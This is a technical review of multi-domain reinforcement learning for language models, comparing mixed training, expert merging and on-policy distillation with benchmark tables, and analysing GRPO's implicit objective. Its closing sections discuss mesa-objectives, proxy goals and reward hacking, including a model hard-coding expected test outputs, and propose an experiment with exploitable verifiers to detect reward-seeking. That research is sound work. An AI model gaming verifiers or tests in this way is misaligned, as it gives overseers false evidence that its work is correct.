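MOPD gives each token its own advantage. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.61 and the update makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is +0.69. The student can therefore learn from a problem it never solves, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is zero when the whole group fails.

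MOPD needs the experts and a set of prompts but no verifier, because the loss doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. For the same reason, the student gets no reward for doing better than its teacher.

### One mixed run against five merged experts

*To Mix or To Merge* compares training one model on mixed domains with training five separate experts and combining them. It reports that mixed training performed about as well as combining the experts and took 58.3% as many GPU hours. An earlier version, with four domains and shorter runs, gave 33.2%. The mixed run took 1,000 steps and the five experts took 2,000 in total, so the saving comes largely from making half as many updates.

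The researchers also compared the two approaches at a similar budget. They trained each of the five experts for only 200 steps, merged them, and tested the result against the 1,000-step mixed model. The mixed model averaged 61.18 over nine tests, and the merged model averaged 57.03. The mixed model scored higher on every test, with the largest gaps on AIME 2024 (81.20 against 71.79) and IFBench (61.22 against 53.44).

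This doesn't necessarily mean that merging lost what the experts had learned. The experts were still improving when their training ended at 200 steps, whereas the mixed model trained continuously for 1,000 steps. The result still favors mixing for a developer with a fixed budget and no experts already trained.

In the earlier, four-domain version, the average score rose from 51.02 before reinforcement learning to 59.99 for the mixed model, 59.41 for the best merged model and 59.26 for the MOPD student. The choice of merging rule mattered more than the choice among these three approaches. Merging with TIES produced the 59.41 average, compared with 57.85 for task arithmetic and 55.86 for simple averaging. Task arithmetic scored lower than TIES partly because it reduced the LiveCodeBench v6 score from 53.43 to 45.14.

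Results on individual problems show that transfer and interference can occur within the same test. The five-domain mixed model scored about 3 points higher than the math expert on AIME 2025, with 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems. Its gains on three problems account for more than the whole lead. The math expert solved these three in 5%, 42% and 42% of attempts, and the mixed model solved them in 55%, 83% and 91%. The mixed model did worse on two other problems, solving them in 70% and 58% of attempts, compared with 91% and 81% for the math expert.

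### Merging, mixing and distilling from the same starting models

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared all three approaches in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. They trained five experts for 300 steps each, merged them by task arithmetic with λ = 0.6, and distilled them into a student over another 300 steps. A separate mixed run took 800 steps. The table shows scores on five of the eight tests and the average over all eight. Each score in the "experts" rows comes from the expert for that test's domain.

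| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench v6 | IFBench | BFCL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, start | 49.1 | 57.2 | 59.6 | 30.3 | 63.9 | 57.0 |
| 4B, experts | 52.3 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 49.0 | 72.2 | 63.9 |
| 4B, merged | 54.9 | 63.4 | 63.9 | 41.0 | 71.8 | 63.7 |
| 4B, mixed | 53.0 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 39.8 | 71.3 | 62.3 |
| 4B, MOPD | 51.2 | 62.3 | 63.1 | 47.3 | 72.4 | 63.3 |
| 8B, start | 19.0 | 46.0 | 45.9 | 25.9 | 58.6 | 42.0 |
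| 8B, experts | 39.2 | 52.5 | 50.9 | 42.8 | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| 8B, merged | 41.4 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 53.7 |
| 8B, mixed | 45.7 | 54.5 | 51.1 | 37.9 | 65.6 | 54.6 |
| 8B, MOPD | 37.1 | 52.2 | 51.1 | 42.8 | 62.2 | 53.2 |

The three approaches differ by at most 1.4 points on average, but by as much as 8.6 on a single test (AIME 2025 with the 8B model). The MOPD students scored close to their teachers in every domain. Merging and mixing beat the math experts on AIME but scored 5 to 9 points below the instruction-following experts on IFBench. Wu, Yang and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem, so sampling noise is small. However, they report no repeated training runs, and the average differences are too small to establish which approach is best overall.

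The costs differ much more:

| Approach | Needs experts | GPU-hours to combine (4B / 8B) | Total, including experts (4B / 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Yes | About 0 | 5,220 / 4,670 |
| Mixed training | No | 3,042 / 3,138 | 3,042 / 3,138 |
| MOPD | Yes | 741 / 899 | 5,960 / 5,569 |

On the 4B model, a mixed step took about 3.8 GPU-hours and an expert step about 3.5. Mixed training used less compute overall because it took 800 steps instead of 1,500. But for a developer who already has the experts, merging takes almost no additional compute, and MOPD takes less than a third as much as a mixed run.

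### Transfer to and from tool use

In *To Mix or To Merge*, other domains helped with tool use only when the model also had tool-use data. Merging pairs of experts gave a similar result. The tool-use expert scored 59.14 on BFCL by itself, 62.28 when merged with the code expert, 61.46 with the math expert, and 60.40 with the instruction-following expert. Merging it with the science expert left the score almost unchanged, at 58.80.

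A plausible reason is that better planning doesn't help a model until it can issue valid calls and respond to the results. Tool-use training teaches these skills, and the reasoning learned from math or code can then help. But the researchers tested each model on BFCL with only one attempt per task, so gains of 1 to 3 points are uncertain.

The BFCL scores of Wu, Yang and colleagues' experts also show little help from other domains, and one large loss:

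| Trained on | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 63.9 | 58.6 |
| Math | 63.1 | 58.2 |
| Science | 64.2 | 58.8 |
| Code | 64.9 | 57.8 |
| Instruction following | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Tool use | 72.2 | 64.9 |

Instruction-following training lowered the 4B model's score by 9.8 points, and the drop grew as training continued. A second 4B expert, trained by updating only small added matrices, lost 11.4 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance in one run. The 8B model lost only 0.9 points. Wu, Yang and colleagues don't establish the cause, and errors in the format of the calls could account for some of the drop.

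The loss disappeared when the combined model also had tool-use training. The merged 4B model scored 71.8 and the mixed one 71.3, close to the tool-use expert's 72.2. Li and colleagues similarly found that adding code data to a mixture of math and puzzles protected coding. Training on tool use changed scores in the other four domains by at most 2 points.

### Why the studies disagree on instruction following

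On IFBench, the mixed model in *To Mix or To Merge* roughly matched the instruction-following expert. In Wu, Yang and colleagues' study, the mixed 4B model scored 9.2 points below the expert, and the mixed 8B model scored 4.9 points below.

Wu, Yang and colleagues say the shortfall arose because instruction following made up only 19% of the mixed data and the other domains didn't help with it. After training on the same number of instruction prompts, the mixed model and the expert had similar IFBench scores. By the end, the mixed model had trained on about 19,400 of these prompts and the expert on 38,400.

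The 19% share can't be the whole explanation, because *To Mix or To Merge* used the same proportions. Its mixed model was also trained on only about half as many instruction prompts as the expert.

The difference seems to be how quickly the experts learned. In the earlier version of *To Mix or To Merge*, an instruction-following expert improved from 38.44 to 56.12 on IFBench in 200 steps. The expert in the current version reached 59.52 after 400 steps, so more than 80% of the gain probably came in the first half of training. In that case, halving the number of prompts sacrifices little of the gain. In Wu, Yang and colleagues' study, by contrast, the 4B expert made only about half its gain from the first half of its prompts.

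Several design choices could explain the faster learning. *To Mix or To Merge* used twice the learning rate and allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of about 16,000. It also started from a base model that its researchers had fine-tuned themselves, whereas Wu, Yang and colleagues used Alibaba's finished models.

The starting model may also have affected transfer. In the earlier version of *To Mix or To Merge*, math training alone raised the IFEval score from 79.48 to 83.18. In Wu, Yang and colleagues' study, no expert trained on a domain other than instruction following changed the score by more than half a point. Neither study varied these choices separately. A longer mixed run, or one with more instruction prompts, would show whether the shortfall in the second study was due only to too little training on instruction following.

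### What the task vectors show

Wu, Yang and colleagues compared the experts' changes by calculating the cosines between their task vectors. They focused on layer 16 because training had moved the middle layers most relative to their size. Math and science had a cosine of 0.022 on the 4B model and 0.051 on the 8B model. For math and code, the values were 0.010 and 0.008, and no pair involving instruction following or tool use exceeded 0.0023 in absolute value. The same division between reasoning pairs and other pairs appeared in every layer.

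Even the largest of these cosines is small. But a layer of the 4B model has roughly 100 million parameters, and two random directions in a space that large would typically have a cosine of about 0.0001, so the overlap between math and science is probably real. It also matches the test scores, since training on math raised GPQA by about as much as training on science did.

*To Mix or To Merge* also measured which parameters changed. Training noticeably changed about 30% of each expert's weights. For any two experts, the weights that changed in both made up 45% to 48% of those that changed in either, compared with 18% expected by chance. The two experts' changes to these shared weights had positive but modest cosine similarities, which were higher among math, code and science than in pairs involving instruction following or tool use. Together, the two studies suggest that experts change many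 of the same weights, but in only weakly related directions.

Training on one domain can hurt another even when their task vectors are nearly orthogonal. The instruction-following and tool-use vectors had a cosine of almost zero, yet instruction-following training lowered the 4B model's BFCL score by 9.8 points. This is consistent with Ding and colleagues' argument that a small weight change can hurt another domain where that domain's loss curves sharply, regardless of the change's angle to the domain's own update.

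The cosines also determine how much of each expert's change survives merging. The part of the merged update that lies along τ_i, as a share of τ_i, is

```
λ · ( 1 + Σ over other experts j of cos(i, j) · |τ_j| / |τ_i| )
```

For instruction following, the cosines are close to zero, so the share is about λ, or 60%. The merged models kept a similar share of the expert's gain on IFBench, 57% at 4B and 66% at 8B. For math on the 8B model, the overlap with science and code would raise the share only to about 64% if the task vectors had equal lengths. Yet the merged model did better on AIME than the math expert, so the other experts must have helped with math mostly through changes in other directions.

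Some of the merged model's advantage in math may come from longer reasoning rather than from combined skills. When Wu, Yang and colleagues raised λ from 0.3 to 1.0 on the 8B model, the average answer grew from 2,042 to 7,334 tokens. The share of answers containing a reasoning trace rose from about 0% to 66%, even though reasoning traces were supposed to be switched off. The researchers chose λ = 0.6 to limit this effect, but by about λ = 0.5 the merged model was already writing longer answers than the experts.

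### Many attempts erase the lead in math

Wu, Yang and colleagues also measured pass@k on AIME 2025 and 2026 with the 4B models. With one attempt per problem, the trained models led the starting model by 4.5 to 6.9 points. The lead shrank with more attempts, and at 32 attempts none of the three combined models was distinguishable from the starting model.

We would expect this if training mainly makes existing solutions more likely. GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has sampled one, so a problem that the model almost never solves produces few useful updates. Merging combines the results of such training. MOPD could in principle introduce new solutions, but here the teachers came from the same starting model and were also trained with RLVR, so they had few new solutions to pass on.

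The result covers only 60 math problems and a starting model that was already strong at math. Cheng and colleagues' puzzle results suggest that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve in less familiar domains. Outside the training domains, none of the three combined models scored below the starting model on a test of factual recall or a test of reasoning over long documents.

### A reported loss in checking reasoning

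Accuracy can stay high while another ability declines. *To Mix or To Merge* had each model judge its own responses in two tests. In one, the model saw only its final answer and judged whether it was correct. In the other, it saw only its reasoning and judged whether this was enough to support a correct answer. The table gives the judging scores, with the results for reasoning split by test.

| Model | Final answers, average | Reasoning, average | AIME 2024 | IFEval | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA |
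|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 71.8 | 83.3 | 91.8 | 72.3 | 95.7 | 73.4 |
| Tool-use expert | 77.1 | 91.1 | 95.3 | 88.5 | 99.4 | 81.1 |
| Merged | 80.6 | 82.3 | 93.3 | 79.1 | 95.8 | 61.1 |
| MOPD | 78.9 | 81.0 | 91.2 | 66.5 | 94.7 | 71.4 |
| Mixed | 73.9 | 58.1 | 86.2 | 27.5 | 76.1 | 42.6 |

Mixed training lowered the average score for judging reasoning by 25 points, while merging and MOPD kept it within about 2 points of its original level. The researchers treat this as a sign of interference and recommend separate experts when self-checking matters.

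The mixed model scored only 27.5 when judging its own reasoning on IFEval, although about 94% of its responses satisfied the constraints. It must have rejected the reasoning behind most of its correct responses, or failed to give a readable verdict, which the researchers counted as a rejection. They suggest that judging reasoning works badly for instruction following because a model may approve a good plan that it then failed to carry out, but such approvals could cause errors on only about 6% of this model's responses, too few to explain its score.

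The model may therefore have become too strict or stopped using the requested format, rather than lost the ability to follow an argument. The researchers used only one prompt for each kind of judgment. The mixed model also trained for more steps than any expert, so longer training could have caused the loss. Testing checkpoints from throughout the mixed run with several judging prompts would help separate these explanations.

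### Balancing the teachers

Distillation also requires a balance between domains. In *Open-MOPD* (2026), a single student trained from three experts did not absorb their abilities equally, even though every prompt went to the right teacher. The paper identifies three causes: domains with longer answers supplied more tokens, the size of the teacher's signal differed between domains, and the signal became outdated when the trainer made several updates from the same answers. Correcting all three reduced the gap that remained after combining the experts from 3.50 points to 0.31.

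The student can also start from a merged model, but distillation can undo some of the gains from merging. In one set of runs in *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter merged model started with 44% of the medical teacher's gain on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, and standard distillation reduced that share in all three training seeds.

A teacher's starting point can also affect whether training is stable. *MOPD* (2026) reports that training became unstable when a 30-billion-parameter student's math teacher was replaced with a stronger model that didn't share the student's starting point. In one version, training collapsed at around step 18. The paper also reports that a 309-billion-parameter student matched or exceeded its teachers on most benchmarks, so a student can surpass its teachers on some tests even though the loss doesn't reward doing so.

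### What developers do, and why

Some developers use mixed reinforcement learning, while others train separate experts and combine them afterward. *To Mix or To Merge* lists DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 as examples of the mixed approach, and GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash as examples of combining experts. According to *Aryabhata 2* (2026), Command A was also built by averaging the weights of separate experts.

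*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that DeepSeek has since replaced its whole mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation from more than ten teachers. Each teacher has a weight in the loss, usually based on its importance, so the developer still has to set proportions. DeepSeek compares probabilities over the full vocabulary because the single-token version gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable. DeepSeek says it switched because distillation largely avoids the performance losses often seen with weight merging and mixed training, but the description of the method includes no experiment comparing these approaches.

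The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar reason, a "see-saw" effect in which improving one skill makes others worse. It adds that existing methods don't make full use of what specialized models can teach. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) reports that mixing domains often caused negative transfer during asynchronous training, which updates the model while answers are still being generated. A long answer may then come from an older version of the model than a short one, so some of the negative transfer may be due to scheduling rather than conflict between the domains. LongCat's developers trained separate experts for science and math, code, and tool use, merged them, and finished with a general stage of reinforcement learning.

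NVIDIA, by contrast, found mixed training more stable than training in stages. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) reports that joint training on tool use and software engineering nearly matched separate training, though neither task helped the other. Merging lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, from 40.4 to 39.4.

Some developers use both joint training and separate experts. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes first training one model on many science and math tasks together, then training twelve specialists, including ones for coding and office work, and distilling them into the final model. Given the transfer results, it would be sensible to mix the domains that help one another and separate the rest, though the report doesn't give this as the reason for its approach.

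Most of these accounts give a developer's reasons but don't measure the interference. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), from Tencent, measures it. The researchers trained a large model only on web-search tasks, and its scores fell on 15 of 18 tests of code, math, science and logic, with the average dropping from 38.9 to 36.9. Learned reward models scored the search answers, so the drop isn't purely an effect of verifiable rewards.

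They then continued the search training and added the four general domains, either by reinforcement learning or by distillation from four experts. With reinforcement learning, the general average stayed at 36.8. With distillation it rose to 40.9, above where the model had started. Much of that advantage depended on training the experts on problems of medium difficulty before harder ones. When the researchers trained the experts without this ordering, distillation reached only 38.1. The experts' training sources also included questions from AIME and GPQA, which are both among the tests, so some of the recovery may come from familiarity with those benchmarks.

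## Whether multi-domain training optimizes one objective

Developers who train separate experts often give the same reason: in a mixed run, improving one skill can make another worse. This makes it tempting to conclude that a mixed run has several competing objectives. But the claim that training "optimizes one objective" can mean three different things:

- The training procedure increases a single number that depends on the model's parameters.
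- One setting of the parameters is best for every domain.
- The trained model itself pursues a single goal.

Any of these can be true when the others are false. Measurements of interference are mainly evidence about whether the domains share a best setting.

### One weighted sum or several measures

Multi-domain training can be seen as maximizing a single objective, J(θ) = Σ p_d · J_d(θ), if the mixture weights p_d stay fixed. The verifiers and the router that selects between them together form one function that maps a prompt and an answer to a reward, with the domain treated as a property of the prompt.

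Dividing the data into domains is also partly arbitrary. Math could itself be divided into algebra and geometry, and an update that improves performance on one math problem can reduce it on another. If every group of prompts with its own pass rate counted as an objective, a run on 10,000 math problems could have 10,000 objectives. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, define the objective as an average over questions and don't divide the questions by domain.

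The argument for several objectives is that the developer, rather than the verifiers, chooses how to weight the domains. A math checker and a set of code tests don't determine how many points of coding accuracy one point of math accuracy is worth, and different weights give a different sum. We can also add any functions, even directly opposed ones, so adding the rewards together doesn't show that they have anything in common.

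A weighted sum of domain scores may not express what the developer wants. Suppose training could produce three models. One scores 90 on math and 30 on code, another scores 30 on math and 90 on code, and a balanced one scores 58 on both. With equal weights, each specialist averages 60 and the balanced model 58. Shifting weight toward either domain raises that specialist's average and leaves the balanced model at 58, so no choice of weights selects the balanced model. A developer who wants it has to maximize something else, such as the lower of the two scores.

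That alternative is also a single number, so this example doesn't refute the case for one objective. A mixed run with fixed weights has one scalar objective, but the developer built it from several measures. Whether the compromise lowers performance in any domain depends on how the domains' best settings are related.

### Two domains that share one parameter

Suppose a model has only one parameter, x, and its performance in domains A and B is

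```
J_A = −(x − 1)²
J_B = −(x + 1)²
```

Domain A is best at x = 1 and domain B at x = −1. If A has weight p and B has weight 1 − p, the weighted sum simplifies to

```
J = −(x − (2p − 1))² − 4p(1 − p)
```

The last term doesn't depend on x, so the sum has one optimum, at x = 2p − 1. With equal weights, the optimum is at x = 0, where both domains' scores are −1. With a weight of p = 0.75 on A, it moves to x = 0.5, where A's score is −0.25 and B's is −2.25. The procedure has one objective for any fixed p, but between x = −1 and x = 1, every step that helps one domain harms the other.

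The same two domains can also help each other:

| x | J_A | J_B |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −16 | −4 |
| −1 | −4 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −4 |

If training starts at x = −3 and uses only domain A, B's score first rises from −4 to 0, because both optima lie in the same direction. Once x passes −1, B's score falls, returning to −4 when A reaches its optimum. A comparison of the first and last checkpoints would show no transfer. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, question-answering training similarly raised the original model's math score but lowered the math score of a model already trained on math.

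Sequential training gives different results from mixing. If each stage runs until it converges, training on A and then B ends at −1, and the reverse order ends at 1. A shorter final stage ends somewhere in between, so the length of a stage can act as an implicit weight on its domain. For example, with a step size of 0.1, each step on B removes a fifth of the remaining distance to −1. Three steps from x = 1 reach about 0.02, almost the same point as mixed training with equal weights.

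### Two domains with separate parameters

Now give each domain its own parameter:

```
J_A = −(x − 1)²
J_B = −(y + 1)²
```

Training on A changes only x, so it can't harm B. The optimum is x = 1 and y = −1 for every weight strictly between 0 and 1, and the order of training doesn't matter. The weights affect only how fast each domain improves. The two domains no longer interfere, even though their objectives have nothing in common.

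Near-orthogonal updates in a language model can be interpreted the same way. Zhu and colleagues compared the total weight changes from reinforcement learning on different domains and found cosines of around 0.00001. When they trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the domains in stages, it scored higher in all four domains than the model trained on a mix of them. It scored 49.3% against 43.2% in science and 43.0% against 37.0% in logic, but the differences in math and code were smaller than 2 points and within the margins of error. These results suggest that the skills can coexist in one model, but that would be equally true if the domains had unrelated objectives.

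Positive transfer is also weaker evidence of a common objective than it seems. Suppose both domains depend on a skill, s, as well as on the disputed parameter:

```
J_A = −(x − 1)² − (s − 1)²
J_B = −(x + 1)² − (s − 1)²
```

If training starts at x = 0 and s = −2, domain B scores −10. Training on A alone until it converges moves both parameters to 1 and raises B's score to −4. B gains 9 points from the change in s, the shared skill, and loses 3 from the change in x, so the transfer is positive even though the two domains have opposite optimal values of x.

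Interference therefore shows that an update helped one domain and hurt another. Training on a single objective can still produce interference, as the one-parameter example shows. Transfer shows that an update helped more than one domain, perhaps through a shared skill or answer format. Neither result shows what goal the trained model has, if it has one.

### Whether real domains have a common optimum

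Unlike the model in the one-parameter example, a language model can answer a math problem correctly without getting a coding problem wrong, and the prompt normally makes clear which kind of problem it is. Davis and Recht point out that, if the model is expressive enough, the best policy gives correct answers with probability 1 on every question. That policy is optimal for all the domains together and for each one separately, whatever the mixture weights.

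The domains would lack a common optimum if their verifiers rewarded different answers to the same prompt, for example if one rewarded a bare final answer to a math problem and another rewarded a full explanation. Most mixtures in the RLVR studies don't have this problem, because each prompt has one verifier.

A real model has limited capacity, data and training time, so it may face trade-offs well before it reaches that ideal. Distillation gives some evidence of how severe these limits are. In Wu, Yang and colleagues' experiments, the distilled 4-billion-parameter student nearly matched both its instruction-following and tool-use teachers, whereas the mixed model fell well short of the instruction-following expert. One set of parameters could therefore hold both skills at nearly expert level, so the mixed model's shortfall came from how it was trained, including how much instruction data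 it used, rather than from a basic incompatibility between the domains.

This shows that interference during a training run is poor evidence that no single set of parameters could do well in both domains. It doesn't prove that the model could reach each domain's true optimum, because the experts were far from perfect and trade-offs might appear at higher scores.

### When the objective changes during a run

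Sequential training optimizes a single objective within each stage, but the objective changes between stages. Yang and colleagues found that training order has large effects, which would be surprising if every order were a way to maximize the same sum.

The result can depend on the starting checkpoint even if the final stage earns full reward, because many policies may answer every question in the last domain correctly while behaving differently elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues restate a theorem from Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with rewards of 1 or 0 converges to the fully rewarded policy closest to the starting policy in KL divergence. The theorem assumes a finite set of outputs and a convex family of policies, which a neural network doesn't generally provide, so it is only a guide to what happens in practice.

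Adaptive weights can remove the single objective altogether. Suppose a and b are the scores in two domains. A rule gives improvements in a a weight of b, and improvements in b a weight of 1 − b. Both scores rise from 0 to 1, and we add up the weighted improvements along the way:

| Order of improvement | Credit for a | Credit for b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a first, then b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b first, then a | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

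If the rule were increasing some fixed function of the two scores, both routes would give the same total, because they start and end at the same scores. No such function exists here. A bandit that reweights domains by recent advantages or gradient agreement also has a sensible rule for each step, but it doesn't necessarily increase one fixed quantity throughout the run. Gradient surgery can also fail to optimize the weighted sum, because it can stop where the domains' gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if their sum isn't zero.

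### How GRPO changes the objective

Even with fixed mixture weights, the algorithm can change what training maximizes. Davis and Recht show this for rewards of 1 or 0. Let q be the model's pass rate on a question, meaning the probability that a sampled answer is correct. They consider objectives of the form

```
J_h = average over questions of h(q)
```

where h is a function that increases with q. If h(q) = q, the objective is average accuracy. The choice of advantage determines h, and for GRPO it is approximately 2 arcsin √q.

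To derive this, let r be an answer's reward and S the gradient of its log-probability. The mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1−q)), so the expected GRPO update for the question is

```
average of  S · (r − q) / √(q(1−q))
```

The average of S over the model's own answers is zero, because raising the probability of some answers must lower that of others. The term with −q therefore drops out. The average of r · S is the gradient of the pass rate, ∇q, because only correct answers contribute to it. This leaves

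```
expected update = ∇q / √(q(1−q))
```

The derivative of 2 arcsin √q with respect to q is 1/√(q(1−q)), so by the chain rule the expected update is the gradient of 2 arcsin √q.

This derivative is the weight that GRPO puts on a small improvement in the pass rate. It is 1/√0.25 = 2 when the model succeeds half the time and 1/√0.09 = 3.33 when it succeeds one time in ten. One percentage point of improvement on the harder question therefore counts 1.67 times as much. The table compares this with other methods that Davis and Recht discuss:

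| Method | h(q) | Weight at q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the raw reward | q | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divide by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 2 arcsin √q | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Train only on correct answers | log q | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
| Divide by the variance | log(q/(1−q)) | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because adjusting the learning rate can offset a constant factor. GRPO gives the same extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right as it gives to hard ones. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so its objective is plain accuracy apart from a constant factor.

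These weights are consistent with the earlier finding that advantages are largest on average when the model succeeds half the time. The weight measures how much a given change in the pass rate counts, but the size of the update also depends on how easily the pass rate changes. When success or failure is almost certain, a small change in the parameters tends to change the pass rate very little.

### How closely real GRPO follows the formula

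The arcsine result assumes that the true mean and standard deviation of the rewards are known, but GRPO estimates both from a small group of answers. Davis and Recht also derive an exact formula for the weight with groups of any size. For groups of eight, the weight is 1.86 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 2.33 at 0.1, so the ratio between the two is 1.25 instead of 1.67. The ideal weight grows without limit as the pass rate approaches zero, but the weight for groups of eight can't exceed √7, or about 2.65.

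Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The idealized derivation sets this constant to zero, and a larger constant moves the objective closer to plain accuracy. The analysis also leaves out clipping and any penalty for drift, so it describes only the main tendency of GRPO.

The change in objective can still matter for a mixture. Suppose two domains have equal weights, and every question within a domain has the same pass rate. An update changes them as follows:

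| | Domain A | Domain B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate before | 50% | 10% | 30.0% |
| Pass rate after | 43% | 16% | 29.5% |
| 2 arcsin √q before | 1.571 | 0.644 | 1.107 |
| 2 arcsin √q after | 1.430 | 0.823 | 1.127 |

The update lowers average accuracy but raises the objective that GRPO actually optimizes. The objective also rises under the exact formula for groups of eight, though by less. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might therefore mistake the loss in domain A for a failure to optimize.

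This is still a single objective, because the weight on each question depends only on that question's pass rate. Any increasing h ranks policies in the same order on a single question, and a model that answered every question correctly would maximize both this objective and plain accuracy. The choice of h matters when improving on some questions makes the model worse on others, or when training stops early. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any h over plain accuracy and expect the best choice to depend on the task.

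The objective also doesn't determine how quickly the domains improve. Wu and colleagues sampled tasks equally and still found large differences in gradient size between them. A developer who wants to weight domains equally may therefore find that some influence the updates more than others. GRPO's rescaling may also make a point of accuracy count for more in one domain than in another.

### From a training objective to a learned goal

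So far, "objective" has meant something that the training procedure increases, but a trained model might also have a goal of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines the "base objective" as the quantity that training uses to select a model. If the selected model itself searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well by some internal standard, that standard is its "mesa-objective".

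A model can do well on the base objective without having any goal. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, not because it searches for ways to do so. They define a system's "behavioral objective" as the objective its behavior appears to optimize. Such an objective can be trivial, because we can describe any system as having the goal of doing exactly what it does. High accuracy in five domains would therefore be consistent with a model that has one general goal, a model that has five separate goals, or a collection of learned procedures that has no goal.

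Training may not determine which goal a model learns. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training, and they lead to different behavior only when the agent meets a blue door or another red object. RLVR can leave a similar ambiguity. If a set of code tests happens to catch every wrong program in the training data, "write a correct program" and "pass the tests" earn the same reward. If later tests are weaker, a wrong program can meet the second goal without meeting the first.

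### Whether varied tasks favor a general goal

Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks make internal search more useful, because a model that searches can work out a solution to each new problem instead of relying on a separate learned rule. They illustrate this with a simple model in which training chooses x to maximize

```
(P − f(x)) / N + x
```

Here P is the total effort available in training, x is the amount of search the model does on each task, and f(x) is the training effort needed for the model to learn to search that much. The remaining effort, P − f(x), goes into task-specific rules and is split among N kinds of task that each need a different policy. If f(x) = x², the best x is N/2, as long as P is large enough. Going from two kinds of task to ten therefore raises the best x from 1 to 5.

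Training on more domains could therefore encourage a more general search procedure. But the transfer between math, code and science shows that they don't need entirely different policies, so the number of domains probably overstates N. Hubinger and colleagues call their definition of N somewhat vague and their model a toy.

A general search procedure also doesn't need a single lasting goal. A reasoning model might use the same method in every domain, trying several approaches and checking each against the conditions in the prompt, while the standard of success would change with each question. Maniparambil and colleagues saw search and checking habits spread from puzzles to math. Those habits fit this description, so they are not evidence of one goal across domains.

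Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect several narrower goals. Working out how each action affects the base objective can take a lot of computation, so training may instead produce a model pursuing simpler proxies that usually go along with reward. A more complex environment offers more possible proxies. In RLVR, these might differ by domain, such as a neatly boxed answer in math and passing tests in code. The paper's arguments are theoretical and date from 2019, before developers used RLVR to train reasoning models. They make both outcomes plausible but don't establish which one training produces.

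### Is reward itself the goal?

Reward is one candidate for a single goal, since every domain supplies it. Alex Turner has argued that reward is not the optimization target. *Two notions of a goal* examines this claim by separating target states, which an agent acts to bring about, from success metrics, which measure how well it did. The essay adds that an agent still optimizes its actions after training ends but no longer learns from feedback.

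In GRPO, the reward affects training only through the advantage, which scales the update. The model usually receives neither number as input, and there may be no reward after training. The updates strengthen whatever computation led to correct answers, and that computation needn't include a representation of reward.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts a reply to Turner's argument by the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post includes a request for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms these are. The answer seems to depend largely on how a system chooses its actions. A program that searches for the move with the highest predicted reward uses reward as a target. A language model trained with GRPO has no such search built in, so Turner's argument applies to it more directly.

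A language model might still learn to seek reward. Its pretraining data describe graders, tests and rewards, so some of its reasoning may already be about how to satisfy a grader. If that reasoning leads to answers the verifier accepts, right or wrong, training can strengthen it. But a model that writes the expected test outputs directly into its program behaves the same way whether it is trying to pass the tests, obtain reward or merely finish the task as it understands it.

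Hubinger and colleagues also compare training with natural selection. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms only for how well they pass on their genes, yet humans care about food, resources, community and mates, and some choose not to have children. If the comparison holds, a single training objective can produce a model with many goals, none of which is that objective. They present this only as an evocative analogy that won't survive close scrutiny. One difference they discuss is that evolution shapes the brain indirectly, through DNA, whereas gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters directly. *Two notions of a goal* says the comparison doesn't help its argument, because humans are born with few target states and learn most of them from feedback during their lives.

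A better test of a learned goal would use situations where the candidate goals call for different actions, as the blue doors do. Researchers could train a model on several domains, then give it problems in each where the verifier accepts a recognizable wrong answer. A model that sought correct answers would ignore these flaws, while one that sought the verifier's approval would exploit any it noticed. If the model exploited them only in code, that would suggest a habit learned in that domain. The researchers would also have to check that the model could recognize the flaws equally well in every domain, because a difference in skill could look like a difference in goals.
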